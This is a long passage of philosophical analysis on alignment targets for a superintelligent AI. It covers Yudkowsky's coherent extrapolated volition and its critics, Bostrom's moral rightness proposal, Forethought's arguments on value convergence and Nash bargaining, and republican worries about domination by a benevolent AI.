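The opposite policy can also cause harm. A genie might warn Fred that his wish will kill people, then grant it when he insists. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between using a genie to murder people and using a bullet.

### Where people agree

The AI then looks for *coherence*, which means strong agreement between many people's volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a slight, muddled one held by 60 per cent, to use Yudkowsky's example.

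He gave no formula, but the village has the same numbers, so a made-up formula can show how this works. Suppose the AI multiplies the number of people by how much they care, from 0 to 10, and by how clear their wish is, from 0 to 1. The sixty care a little about having their days free and are muddled about it, so they score 60 × 2 × 0.5 = 60. The ten who want to live without AI care a great deal and are clear about it, so they score 10 × 9 × 1 = 90. The ten would win, though they would lose a vote by six to one. This seems fair if the ten stand to lose their way of life while many of the sixty would soon want their jobs back.

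In Yudkowsky's scheme, the AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose the village has a thousand possible futures. If the AI rules out one by mistake, 999 remain, but if it steers the village into one by mistake, the villagers lose all the others. So the AI can heed a warning even from very distant future selves, but it needs much better evidence before it obeys their commands. Yudkowsky imagined that our remote successors would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we could not understand. That would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have.

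This argument is sensible when the "no" is narrow, but whether it is narrow depends on how someone describes the choice. Stopping the AI from doing the village's work sounds like ruling out one future, but it also means the sixty have to keep working.

Where volitions diverge, the AI leaves the options open for people to decide. If volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate, an AI early in its development should call a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing. Yudkowsky hoped for more agreement than current politics suggests, partly because hatreds tend to cancel out. Two peoples who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. Whether real people's values would converge is an empirical question, and Yudkowsky offered little evidence that they would.

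In the village, the AI would presumably stop a flood or cure an epidemic, because nearly everyone would want it to. It would not take over all the work while forty villagers object and sixty are muddled. It would probably let the villagers choose their own pots, so the potter would keep her workshop but might not have customers. The ten would do well at first. But if the AI found that they would drop their objection after a long education, it would give their "no" less weight and overrule them on the basis of views they do not yet hold.

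### A first step that may replace itself

Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky demoted these weighting rules to suggestions for a nice world to live in, alongside others such as a small set of background rules that people could understand. He realised he had confused what would make a nice world with where the AI should start. CEV was only an *initial dynamic*, which the AI would use to work out what procedure people would want it to follow before switching to that procedure. People might choose a better way of extrapolating, a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all.

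He thought that requiring compromise would get in the way at this stage, because people would have to compromise even on whether to stop compromising. In his view, a sufficiently clear win should be able to rewrite the starting procedure outright. The weighting rules protected the ten villagers, but the other ninety can replace those rules if they are clear and firm enough. The ten will then have only the protection that the ninety decide to give them.

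Everything was to be replaceable because the programmers might be wrong. Yudkowsky complained that people who proposed lists of moral principles for an AI never planned for getting the principles wrong. Later generations may regard some ordinary practice of ours as we regard slavery. He suggested keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school, among other examples. An AI that extrapolates moral growth might discover this early, and could change a rule now if people would predictably scream at it later.

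Yudkowsky conceded that starting from different reasonable definitions of volition could still lead to different end points, and that humanity would approve of whichever one it reached. He didn't mind which one that was, as long as it was a nice place to live. But a hedonist and a monk might call different end points nice, and the AI would have no neutral way to choose between them.

Yudkowsky suggested that before the AI acts, a *Last Judge*, a person with unusual tolerance and breadth of mind, could look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a better future might look horrible to the judge. An American of 1800 would have been disgusted by much of the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge who rejected whatever shocked him would reject moral progress as well as disaster.

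The judge can stop the AI but can't correct it. Similarly, Yudkowsky would let the programmers switch the AI off but not steer it towards a result they preferred. If the first definition of volition failed, he wanted them to rethink their whole strategy before trying again, and he would allow them perhaps three tries in all. Choosing among three outcomes would give them log₂3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits, and he thought they should be extremely reluctant to go that far.

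### The dispute over a bill of rights

Yudkowsky admitted that most of extrapolated humanity might be selfish. If 80 per cent of people formed one coherent group and 20 per cent another, the majority might vote to disenfranchise the minority, or to make sure the minority grew up selfish too. He called this a real possibility and declined to rule it out in advance.

A reader, Christian Rovner, objected in an exchange that Yudkowsky printed with the essay. Yudkowsky answered that Rovner was uncomfortable because he believed in inalienable rights, which hold regardless of what anyone thinks of them. But an AI can learn about such rights only from the people who believe in them. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner replied, "Not over me, but over themselves."

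That would require the AI to start from individual wishes, which Yudkowsky thought would be impossible to undo. Rovner said he was a libertarian and that libertarianism means not imposing your will on others. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. Yudkowsky granted that if libertarians are right, it is wrong to build an AI that allows coercion at all. But he wasn't sure they were right, and he thought either humanity or the programmers had to have the final say. Rovner said he understood but still felt uncomfortable.

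Yudkowsky expected humanity's extrapolated volition to produce a bill of rights, perhaps one that nobody could repeal. But he refused to write one himself because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He also considered what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future. He would tell them not to build their own values into the AI, and he followed that advice himself because they would tell him the same.

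This is a good argument against letting programmers write whatever rights they like, but a weaker one for starting with no rights at all. Yudkowsky preferred a collective start because humanity can move from a collective system to an individual one but not back. But disenfranchising 20 per cent of people may be just as hard to reverse, since they could no longer vote to reverse it. A rule that nobody may lose their say would protect the self-correction he wanted. This rule would still be a moral choice by the programmers, but so is the decision to count everyone, as he admitted.

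### The later version

Yudkowsky restated the proposal more briefly in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment. In this version, the AI does what people would want if they had more knowledge, more time to consider arguments, and better self-understanding and self-control. The summary no longer mentions growing up together. It also treats disagreement more simply. If people agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI prevents them from being turned into paperclips and leaves the toppings alone.

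The biggest change is the timing. In 2004 he described CEV as emergency first aid for humanity. On Arbital he regards it as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt, because even a phrase like "know more" is hard to define and the AI would act on its own with no fixed end to its task. He thinks a more limited AI should deal with the immediate danger first, and people could agree in advance to pursue CEV next.

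He compares this agreement to one between two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure built in, but both might accept an AI that applies good scientific method and reports what it finds. This works for the electron because both scientists expect the method to find a mass that doesn't depend on them. People who disagree about values may not expect to find an answer that is independent of them. Yudkowsky allows for this. Alice and Bob may foresee that their extrapolated volitions will differ, he says, but neither can give other people a reason to prefer one over the other. The obvious compromise is then to count everyone's.

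A commenter on the same page doubts that equal votes are the obvious choice. A rich woman might want votes in proportion to current influence, and a mother of many children might want votes for future generations. Equal votes would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators who could stop the project, so the proposal might not remove the motive to fight. Yudkowsky would count everyone alive now and no animals. He argues that if people would care about animals on reflection, their volitions will protect the animals, and that a small minority with strong feelings could be enough.

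Thomas Cederborg pointed out a danger in giving strong feelings extra weight. In one version of the procedure, delegates for different values bargain, and if they fail to agree, the AI picks one person at random and does whatever that person wants. Suppose 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a good life is good. Each of the others then expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 if the bargaining fails, which is worse than getting nothing. They would therefore give up all their resources to be left alone. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky agreed that this is a sufficient reason to reject the random choice. He added that anyone who could miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

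Arbital also contains a new safeguard against the selfish 80 per cent. The AI extrapolates everyone's volition, then checks whether the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors would approve the result. If not, it extrapolates everyone's volition again but leaves out the parts of people that would ignore others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors' extrapolated volition rejects that result too, the AI shuts down. This gives Rovner some of what he wanted, since decent contributors would presumably reject a world that disenfranchised a fifth of humanity. But it also gives a small group a veto over everybody else, and a disenfranchised minority would depend on that group's support.

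### Advice from a stranger

To find out where people agree, the AI has to know what each of them would want, and philosophers had found problems with this idea before Yudkowsky wrote about it. Connie Rosati (1995) gave the name "Ideal Advisor" to theories that define your good as whatever a fully informed version of you would want for you. This advisor compares all the lives you could lead and picks the best. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable.

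Sobel starts from the claim that you can judge some lives only by living them. The potter's adviser would have to know what it is like to make pots all her life, to be idle, and to live without machines. But living one life can change how she experiences the next. After forty years of idleness, for example, the workshop may seem like drudgery. So the order in which she tries these lives affects what she concludes. And because she remembers making pots, she can't learn what idleness is like for someone who has known nothing else.

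She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel replied that she would then judge every life from a point of view she had in none of them, and that the experience might drive her mad. He also objected that advisers taken from different times in her life may disagree, and that an adviser who has known near-perfection may decide the actual potter would be better off dead.

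These objections rest on the idea that we value things as we do partly because we are limited. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". The potter may love her craft partly because she has one life and two hands, and a being without those limits may not be able to see what she sees in it.

Rosati also doubted that the informed self has any authority over the actual one. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, explains her objection that such theories identify a person with her current motives, although her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu replied that a person's ideals are among her motives. CEV includes a similar reply, since the AI consults the people we wish we were. This helps as long as the ideals survive. If fifty years of simulated reflection leave the potter with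 no interest in pots, she can fairly ask why her simulated self's opinion should matter. The answer is better if the change came from correcting her mistakes than if it came from the influence of the people around her.

An essay on the discussion site LessWrong, co-written by a user called crazy88, suggests a parliament. The AI simulates many versions of the potter, who start from different times in her life and develop along different paths, and lets them vote and trade. This deals with disagreements between advisers and requires no amnesia, but the order of learning still matters. If 60 per cent of the paths lead her to prefer the workshop and 40 per cent idleness, the result depends on which paths the AI samples. The essay concedes that the versions would need to be selected carefully, since most of those chosen at random might be mad.

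The better-off-dead objection remains, but commenters on crazy88's essay gave two good answers to it. One, who calls himself Eliezer and is presumably Yudkowsky, pointed out that people feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. An adviser who compares the potter's life with her own will feel the difference as a terrible loss, but a consistent adviser would judge the potter's life by what it is like for the potter. Another commenter thought that an adviser who had known something much better would want to raise the potter to that level, not kill her.

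Sobel also seems to require that the adviser never make a mistake. The writer Gwern, who reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism*, replies that any moral system would fail this test. According to the crazy88 essay, a philosophical definition of the good has to be right in every case, whereas an AI only needs an estimate good enough to produce a decent world.

This defence works if there is something for the estimate to be right about. But on Arbital, Yudkowsky goes further and identifies what is right, for a given speaker, with the speaker's extrapolated volition. If that volition depends on the order of learning, no further fact makes one order correct. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* accepts this. If some of your informed selves prefer one life and some another, perhaps neither is better for you, just as some heads are neither bald nor not bald. An AI that leaves options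 open could handle a few such cases, but if most important choices were like this, it would have very little to guide its actions.

### Hibbard and Kruel

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) found it hard to imagine one volition that would hold across all the possible futures a prediction covers, especially while the laws of physics are unsettled. Yudkowsky's proposal required less than that. The AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would accept some proposal, without being able to predict any one person's answer. If it could not predict even that much, it would shut down safely.

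Hibbard objected that shutting down one AI does not stop other people from building a more dangerous one. He was right about this, and the 2004 essay has no good answer. He also thought that the American government would take over any small project close to success, so people who wanted a friendly AI could not ignore politics. Yudkowsky's later plan, in which a more limited AI deals with the immediate danger first, is a partial reply, though somebody has to control that AI.

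Hibbard also criticised the idea of computing a "final" volition for humanity, since history has no final state. The criticism is partly unfair, because CEV can replace itself and Yudkowsky expected people to move gradually to direct voting as they became wise enough. Still, anyone who values autonomy has a reason to prefer waiting to hear what people say over predicting it. Hibbard wanted the AI to keep interacting with people and to learn what makes them happy in the long run. That keeps people involved but brings back the problems of an AI that aims at happiness.

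In *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Alexander Kruel denied that there is anything people "really" want. A forager wants to hunt well and become chief. In other circumstances, the same man might have been a vegetarian mathematician who cared only about abstract problems. Kruel thought that teaching the forager mathematics would give him new values rather than reveal his true ones. Similarly, a person who would naturally cooperate with a stranger might decide to betray him after learning game theory.

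One commenter replied that if values depend on circumstances, the AI's question is harder but still has an answer. Another thought that learning game theory should change your behaviour only if it shows you a better way to get what you already wanted. This explains Fred and his diamond well, but it fits the forager less well, because hunting and mathematics don't look like two ways of getting the same thing. The same commenter suggested that both may serve a deeper aim, such as status. If so, the AI has to decide whether to extrapolate the desire to hunt or the desire for status, which the forager may never have distinguished.

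Kruel also feared that such an AI would spoil discovery, because nobody would admire an economist for a result that a machine could have supplied at once. Commenters answered that people who valued discovery could have the AI withhold its answers. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2004 that people would want no more than first aid from the AI and would prefer to do humanity's work themselves. Kruel replied that the remaining problems would still be artificial, because people would be choosing to solve them slowly. The potter's work would be artificial in a similar way if her neighbours bought her pots only to be kind. One commenter noted that by the time the AI learns that people would rather have had real problems, it may be too late to restore them.

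### Moral rightness and moral permissibility

CEV fits the desire account best, because that account defines a person's good as what she would want if informed. On the other accounts, CEV is friendly only if reflection leads people to the right conclusion. A hedonist may worry that informed people will still refuse the experience machine, as most of Weijers's students did. A perfectionist may fear that they will choose idleness. Yudkowsky told believers that if some scripture is the source of all goodness, CEV would reflect that, because people who knew more would see it. But a believer who thinks faith comes from grace or long practice has no reason to expect more information to produce it.

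The philosopher David Enoch has argued that people who base value on wants have trouble explaining why they correct those wants first. He compares wants to a watch, in a passage that Gwern quotes in *Against utilitarianism*. We check a watch's battery because we want the watch to show the correct time. If the time were simply whatever the watch showed, we would have no reason to check the battery. So correcting people's wants seems to assume that there is something wants can get right or wrong. A defender of the view can answer that people themselves want to act on good information, but this answer works less well for someone who prefers her illusions.

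If there is a truth about what is good, the AI might look for it directly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered this approach in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risks of very capable AI. Under his *moral rightness* proposal, the AI would use its superior intelligence to find out what is morally right, and then do it. Nobody would have to decide whose wishes to count or how much agreement to require. The AI would also refuse to do something monstrous even if all of humanity would want it on reflection.

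The disadvantage of having an AI do what is morally right is that people might hate the result. If the right action is to produce as much pleasure as possible, the AI might convert all the matter it can reach, including us, into whatever feels pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom suggested that we might prefer to keep the Milky Way for ourselves and let the AI use the other hundred billion or so galaxies for pleasure. We would give up almost none of the moral value, but an AI with this goal would not allow us even that. There may also be no moral truth, so the AI would need instructions for that case, such as following CEV or shutting down.

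He therefore described a milder goal, *moral permissibility*. The AI would do what humanity's CEV prefers among the morally permissible options. If morality permits many things, people keep most of their choices. If it always requires the single best action, only one option is permissible, so the milder goal makes no difference.

Moral permissibility could also settle the dispute between Rovner and Yudkowsky. If it is wrong to disenfranchise a fifth of humanity, the AI would refuse to do it however the vote went, even if no programmer had specified a right against it. But this protection depends on what morality turns out to require. The ten villagers might find that they have a right to live without AI, or that their neighbours' claim to a safe water supply comes first.

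## Dividing the future by bargaining when values do not converge

Coherent extrapolated volition gives an AI guidance only where people's informed wishes agree. If people would still disagree after long reflection, the AI could instead help them strike a bargain that gives each group part of what it wants. People would hardly need a bargain if reflection led them to agree, so the first question is how likely such agreement is.

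### Why present agreement may not last

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought, argues that when people with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, this is weak evidence that they will agree in the future. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so a hedonist and a desire theorist can both want people to be healthy, though neither thinks health is good in itself. But their accounts of a good life diverge as the power to improve lives grows, so the agreement may end once technology can supply pleasure or satisfy desires directly.

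People also agree because disagreeing has bad consequences for them. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the American government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of polygamy, but their disapproval began with that pressure. People who need one another's goodwill less may feel less pressure to agree.

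People's values may also seem similar now because nobody has yet reflected for very long. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have put them far apart. This analogy assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same place. If good arguments draw people towards the same values, more reflection will bring them closer. The analogy therefore shows only that similarity now is weak evidence of similarity after long reflection.

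Much of the world has given up slavery and come to approve of democracy, but this moral progress may be a weak reason for hope. People today judge the past by today's values, so they see improvement. A utilitarian who wants as many happy people as possible could regard the shift to small families as a great loss. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, in which case they may not survive in an economy that has no use for human labour. And much of the progress came from mistreated people who organised and protested. Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't protest. Designers could also make digital minds that never complain.

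### What convergence would take

Forethought argues that convergence would produce a very good future only if most people with power reached the same moral view, the view was correct, and they acted on it. They would also need to be motivated to do whatever is best, even if it turns out to be something unexpected. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she would keep doing this after learning that something else was better, she cares about the poor but lacks this motive.

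Superintelligent advisers could help with part of this by correcting factual mistakes and bad reasoning, and by running billions of simulated reflections for each person. But people might still ignore the results. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is mistaken. A man buying his wife a birthday present may suspect that after a million years of ethical reflection he would give the money to strangers, but he will probably buy the present anyway.

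Great wealth might make people more generous. Someone who has everything she wants for herself, and cares even slightly about others, would spend the rest of her money on them. But some selfish wants have no natural limit, such as a wish to collect galaxies. Today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Forethought treats this as weak evidence against the idea that wealth makes people more generous.

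The essay's main argument against convergence applies however generous people are. Objective moral truths, if they exist, may well seem alien to us, and people who learned them might not care. Without such truths, nothing outside people's own values would lead them to agree. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted the greatest possible total of pleasure, would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. It is hard to see why they would reach the same answers to all of this by reflecting separately.

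But they might not need to. Yudkowsky hoped only for a nice place to live, and the two utilitarians could easily agree on that. Their remaining disagreement is a disaster only if a future that narrowly misses the ideal loses most of its value.

### Carlsmith's argument about human differences

Yudkowsky's fear of AI depends partly on the idea that near misses lose most of the value. Joe Carlsmith explains the reasoning in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Two sets of values may lead to much the same choices in ordinary life. But a very powerful agent searches a huge range of possible futures for the one that scores highest on its own values. Among such extreme futures, scores on the two sets may no longer be correlated, so the future the agent picks may be no better than a random one when judged by the other set.

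Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to railway lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it makes no difference which line you take. After West Oakland, one train goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

The same reasoning applies to humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future of one perfect experience repeated forever, or of people in experience machines. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of futures that have lost their value. If these friends kept their views after reflection, then from Yudkowsky's standpoint, giving one of them unlimited power would be like giving it to an AI that wants only paperclips.

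We could avoid this conclusion in several ways, but each has a problem. We could suppose that humans would converge, which Carlsmith calls a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". We could suppose that people's selfish wants are limited, leaving enough for everyone else's, but then an AI with limited wants might be safe too. Or we could deny that small differences in values matter so much. This seems the most natural reply, but it also makes an AI with slightly wrong values less frightening.

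Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that nobody can trust anyone else with the future. You could not even trust yourself next year, since you might have fallen in love or read a book that changed you. Carlsmith doesn't believe this. He thinks many people, given unlimited power, would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But he points out that people have never shared one set of values, and that they live together partly because nobody has been able to impose theirs on everyone. Besides a balance of power, people who care about good things need enough power to protect them, because a balance between AIs that want staples and AIs that want drawing pins could leave nothing worth having.

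A commenter on the essay objects that if adding powerful beings with different values were always bad for us, population growth would be too. Yet few people think they would be better off on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion, even though each person would have a larger share of the power. The objection is a good one for newcomers who trade with us and live under the same laws, but much weaker for beings so powerful that we have nothing to offer them. The commenter also makes an exception for AIs that are warlike or band together against humans.

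### Trade between values

People who will never agree can still trade. A millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can collect most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most of their owners would rather have the money. People can trade for moral reasons too. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. In a summary of the Forethought essay, Will MacAskill imagines environmentalists who want to preserve natural ecosystems and utilitarians who want to spread joy as widely as possible. The environmentalists could have the Earth and the utilitarians the distant galaxies, and both would get most of what they want.

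Sometimes the same resources can satisfy two groups' values. If one group cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. Forethought calls this a "hybrid good". It might give each group far more than half the value it would get from controlling all the resources.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing between possible bargains. For each one, we calculate how much each side gains compared with having no agreement, multiply those gains, and choose the bargain with the largest product. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* applies this rule to deep ecologists, who value wild nature for its own sake, and animal welfarists, who care how much the animals in it suffer.

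In a simpler case, two views, A and B, have to divide the future's resources. A gets a fraction *x* and B gets the rest. A has constant returns, so its utility is *x*. B has diminishing returns, so its utility is √(1 − *x*). Without an agreement, both get zero.

Nash's rule selects the *x* that maximises *x*√(1 − *x*). The same *x* maximises the square, *x*²(1 − *x*), whose slope is 2*x* − 3*x*². The slope is zero at *x* = 2/3, so A gets two thirds of the resources and B one third. Their utilities are about 0.67 and 0.58. If they tossed a coin for everything instead, each would have an even chance of 1 or 0, an expected utility of 0.5, so both do better by bargaining.

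B might still complain. An equal division would have given it 0.71, and it gets less because it is easier to satisfy. Nash's rule reasonably describes a bargain that both sides could accept, but it doesn't follow that the result is fair.

The gain also depends on B's diminishing returns. If neither view has diminishing returns, the rule gives each half, which is worth 0.5, the same as the expected value of the coin flip. This could become the usual case, because people rich enough to satisfy their limited wants may start competing for galaxies. Similar values can also reduce the gain. Two groups who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because nobody can devote the same act of worship to both gods.

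Another difficulty is when to make the deal. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. Two farmers who don't know whose well will run dry both have a reason to agree to share water. After one well dries up, the owner of the other has no such reason. Similarly, people who don't yet know what they will value after reflection may agree to protect whoever ends up in the minority. But a lasting agreement made before that reflection might be a bad one.

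### Threats

In the example, A could do nothing to B except refuse to agree. Suppose A can also threaten to create something B hates, without making itself worse off, so that failing to agree would leave B with a utility of −1. Nash's rule now maximises *x*(√(1 − *x*) + 1), which gives A eight ninths of the resources and B one ninth. B's utility falls from 0.58 to 0.33, although A has not carried out the threat and may never have to.

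People who care about others are especially easy to threaten. If Bob objects to cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her resources. If he is too decent to make threats of his own, he can lose most of what he has.

The outcome is worse if somebody carries out a threat. In *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill (2025) considers a future in which executed threats take up 1 per cent of resources. If bad things count as much as good ones, the value of the future falls from 100 to 98. If they count 100 times as much, the total falls below zero and an empty universe would have been better, as in Cederborg's objection to picking a random person to rule.

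A superintelligence could perhaps enforce a law against threats, but someone would have to define what counts as a threat. Existing law forbids threats of violence, but it allows Bob to tell Alice that he will be sad unless she gives him money, even if his sadness distresses her. An AI that ran the negotiations could base each side's fallback on what that side would have if the others left it alone, so that nobody gained by preparing to do harm. This would cancel A's advantage in the example. But the villagers would probably disagree about what counts as leaving someone alone, particularly where they share a river.

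A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether blackmail would fade away if moral truths exist and smarter people learn them. The authors replied that even then, people may not act on the right moral views. They have not studied threats in depth, and they say little has been published on the subject, partly because writing about threats may give people ideas.

### Unequal power and people with no seat

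A strong party can get most of the future without threatening anyone. Suppose that without an agreement A would keep 60 per cent of the resources and B would have nothing. Nash's rule then gives A about 87 per cent and B 13 per cent. Both gain, but the result preserves A's original advantage, whether or not A came by it honestly.

The essay *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* accepts that trade tends to make the rich richer and that efficient bargaining does not guarantee fairness, but suggests that this may be acceptable if everyone's wealth grows by many orders of magnitude. This argument is persuasive for food, medicine and houses, since someone with a million times today's wealth can have plenty of these even if her neighbour has twice as much. It is less persuasive for political influence, because one person can have more of it only if others have less.

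Children, future people and animals can't bargain, so they get only what those who can bargain will pay for on their behalf. Suppose it would cost a farmer 5 units to give his hens more room. The hens get the room if his neighbours care enough to pay him 8, but not if they would pay only 4. The hens' own suffering isn't counted, even if it amounts to 1,000 units. Forethought hopes that a minority who care about digital minds could buy better treatment for them in this way, which would be possible if better treatment costs little. But the minds would then depend on the minority's wealth and continued concern.

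Some people want a practice stopped everywhere, not only where they live. The ten villagers who want to live without AI could be content with their own land. But if they believed that nobody should use AI, every household that used it would be a loss to them, however far away it was. They might accept limited use in return for something else, but that would mean consenting to what they think is wrong, and some would refuse. Similarly, some environmentalists would like most of the universe to remain untouched, so every galaxy people settle would be a concession for them.

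If a majority can get its way by voting, it may not bargain with the minority. Most rich countries have banned MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most voters don't much want and a minority values highly. MacAskill fears that a generally liberal future society could ban the best things available to it for the same reason.

### A very good future as a narrow target

Suppose the bargain succeeds and nobody makes threats. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill describes what he calls a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live in great happiness, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, on an unspoiled Earth or beyond it. Animals suffer very little, and bargaining has replaced war. He argues that even this future could fall far short of the best achievable one.

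One of his reasons is that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are five, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is then 0.5, but the average product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others still scores only 0.034. Like Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, this result depends on multiplying the factors instead of adding them. A society that gets one factor right is also more likely to get the others right, which would raise the average product.

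His other main reason is the size of the reachable universe, which contains about 20 billion galaxies. If value increases linearly with resources, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. If a bargain gives people who hold this view 1 per cent of the galaxies, and everyone else uses theirs for things these people consider worthless, then by their measure 99 per cent of the possible value is lost. MacAskill guesses that the future, if humanity survives, will on average be 5 to 10 per cent as good as it could be. He thinks trade between people with different moral views is the most likely way to get close to the best future.

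On a linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of the near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed utopia in our solar system. Many people will reject a measure that gives such results, and MacAskill agrees that this looks fanatical. He replies that a ceiling on value causes problems too. If the good and bad things in a future count separately and only the good ones have a ceiling, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars could lose most of its value because of the suffering around one of them. This is a problem for that kind of ceiling, but it seems easier to accept than the gamble. Someone can also decline to put a number on the whole future and still think that some futures are better than others.

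In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warned against thinking of a future that scores close to zero as bleak, because the joy and discovery in a common-sense utopia would be real and could dwarf everything people have enjoyed so far. He also described people who could reasonably expect to be satisfied. Some want only their own part of the universe to be as they like it and the rest to contain nothing repugnant. Others want things that require very little sacrifice from everyone else. He thought such positions were weaker than they first appear, but not hopeless.

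Another contributor to the thread questioned aiming at a narrow target at all, arguing that if people will probably miss it, they may do better to keep improving the society they have and settle for a very good one. MacAskill's numbers make him seem further from this view than he is. He thinks it would be a great mistake to commit to any particular ideal now, and he would rather aim for a society that keeps its options open and makes its large decisions thoughtfully. The disagreement matters most if settling for a very good society means giving up the chance of a better one.

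### Who would call a bargained future friendly

Bargaining comes closest to being justified under the desire account, because a good bargain gives many people much of what they want. But it gives the most to those with the most to offer, and under the desire account, power doesn't make a person's wishes matter more to her than the potter's matter to the potter. A hedonist who cares only about how each life goes could accept the bargain if everyone's share were large enough for a pleasant life. If she also wants the greatest possible total pleasure, she will regard most of the other groups' galaxies as wasted.

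Objective-list theorists would be glad that people could keep their books and friends, and value pluralists would welcome a future in which different groups pursued different goods. Both might worry about a group that used its share to put its children in experience machines. A religious believer could accept a bargain that gave her land for worship, but not one that required her to stop worshipping.

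Aristotle would have wanted more than a bargain, because he argued in the *Politics* that a city exists to help its citizens live well, not merely for trade and mutual protection. The communal view of the *Mencius* raises a similar difficulty. The potter wants her neighbours to use her pots because they value her work. If they signed a contract to use the pots in return for her vote, she would have customers but not the relationship she wanted.

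Forethought expects superintelligence to make unbreakable agreements possible, which would remove one of the main obstacles to trade between groups that distrust each other. People who object to domination would ask who enforces these agreements. An enforcer that can make every party comply has to be stronger than all of them, so they could not stop it if it began to misread the agreement.

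## A benevolent AI that no one can overrule

An AI strong enough to hold every party to a bargain might also be completely kind. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that people living under such an AI would still be unfree, because everything they had would depend on the AI staying kind.

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that once computers took control, we would survive at their sufferance, and that if we were lucky, they might keep us as pets. Some people like the idea. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that "we want to be the family pet". In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) uses an aeroplane analogy to explain why it matters whether they are right. People board planes despite the risk of a crash because they will probably arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever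 the odds. Similarly, if life as a pet is bad and a superintelligence can offer nothing better, we can reject the superintelligence without calculating how likely it is to kill us.

### What counts as domination

Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of republicanism, a tradition of thinking about freedom that goes back to ancient Rome. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) begins with the Roman slave. A slave with an easygoing master might do as he liked all day, but only because his master let him, whereas the law protected a free citizen's ability to make the important choices in his life, whatever anyone else wished.

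On Pettit's account, somebody interferes with your choice if they remove an option, penalise it, deceive or manipulate you about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. Somebody dominates you if they can interfere at will, even if they never do. Pettit's example is an employer who could sack people for talking about politics but lets them say what they like at election time, so they speak only with the employer's permission.

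Republicans traditionally call such power "arbitrary", by which they mean unchecked. Power can be arbitrary even if a ruler uses it wisely and fairly. It stops being arbitrary only when the people under it have some control over it. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit explained this control as contestability, meaning that people can effectively challenge a decision that doesn't serve their interests as they see them. A tenant has this kind of control if she can get a court to stop her eviction, but not if she can only ask her landlord to reconsider.

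Nobody can have complete protection from everyone else, so Pettit needs a standard for how much is enough. He uses the "eyeball test", which requires that people be secure enough to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference because of the other's power to interfere. People can have such a reason without feeling afraid or deferential. A servant brave enough to stare his master down is still in his master's power, and so is someone who never finds out that he has a master.

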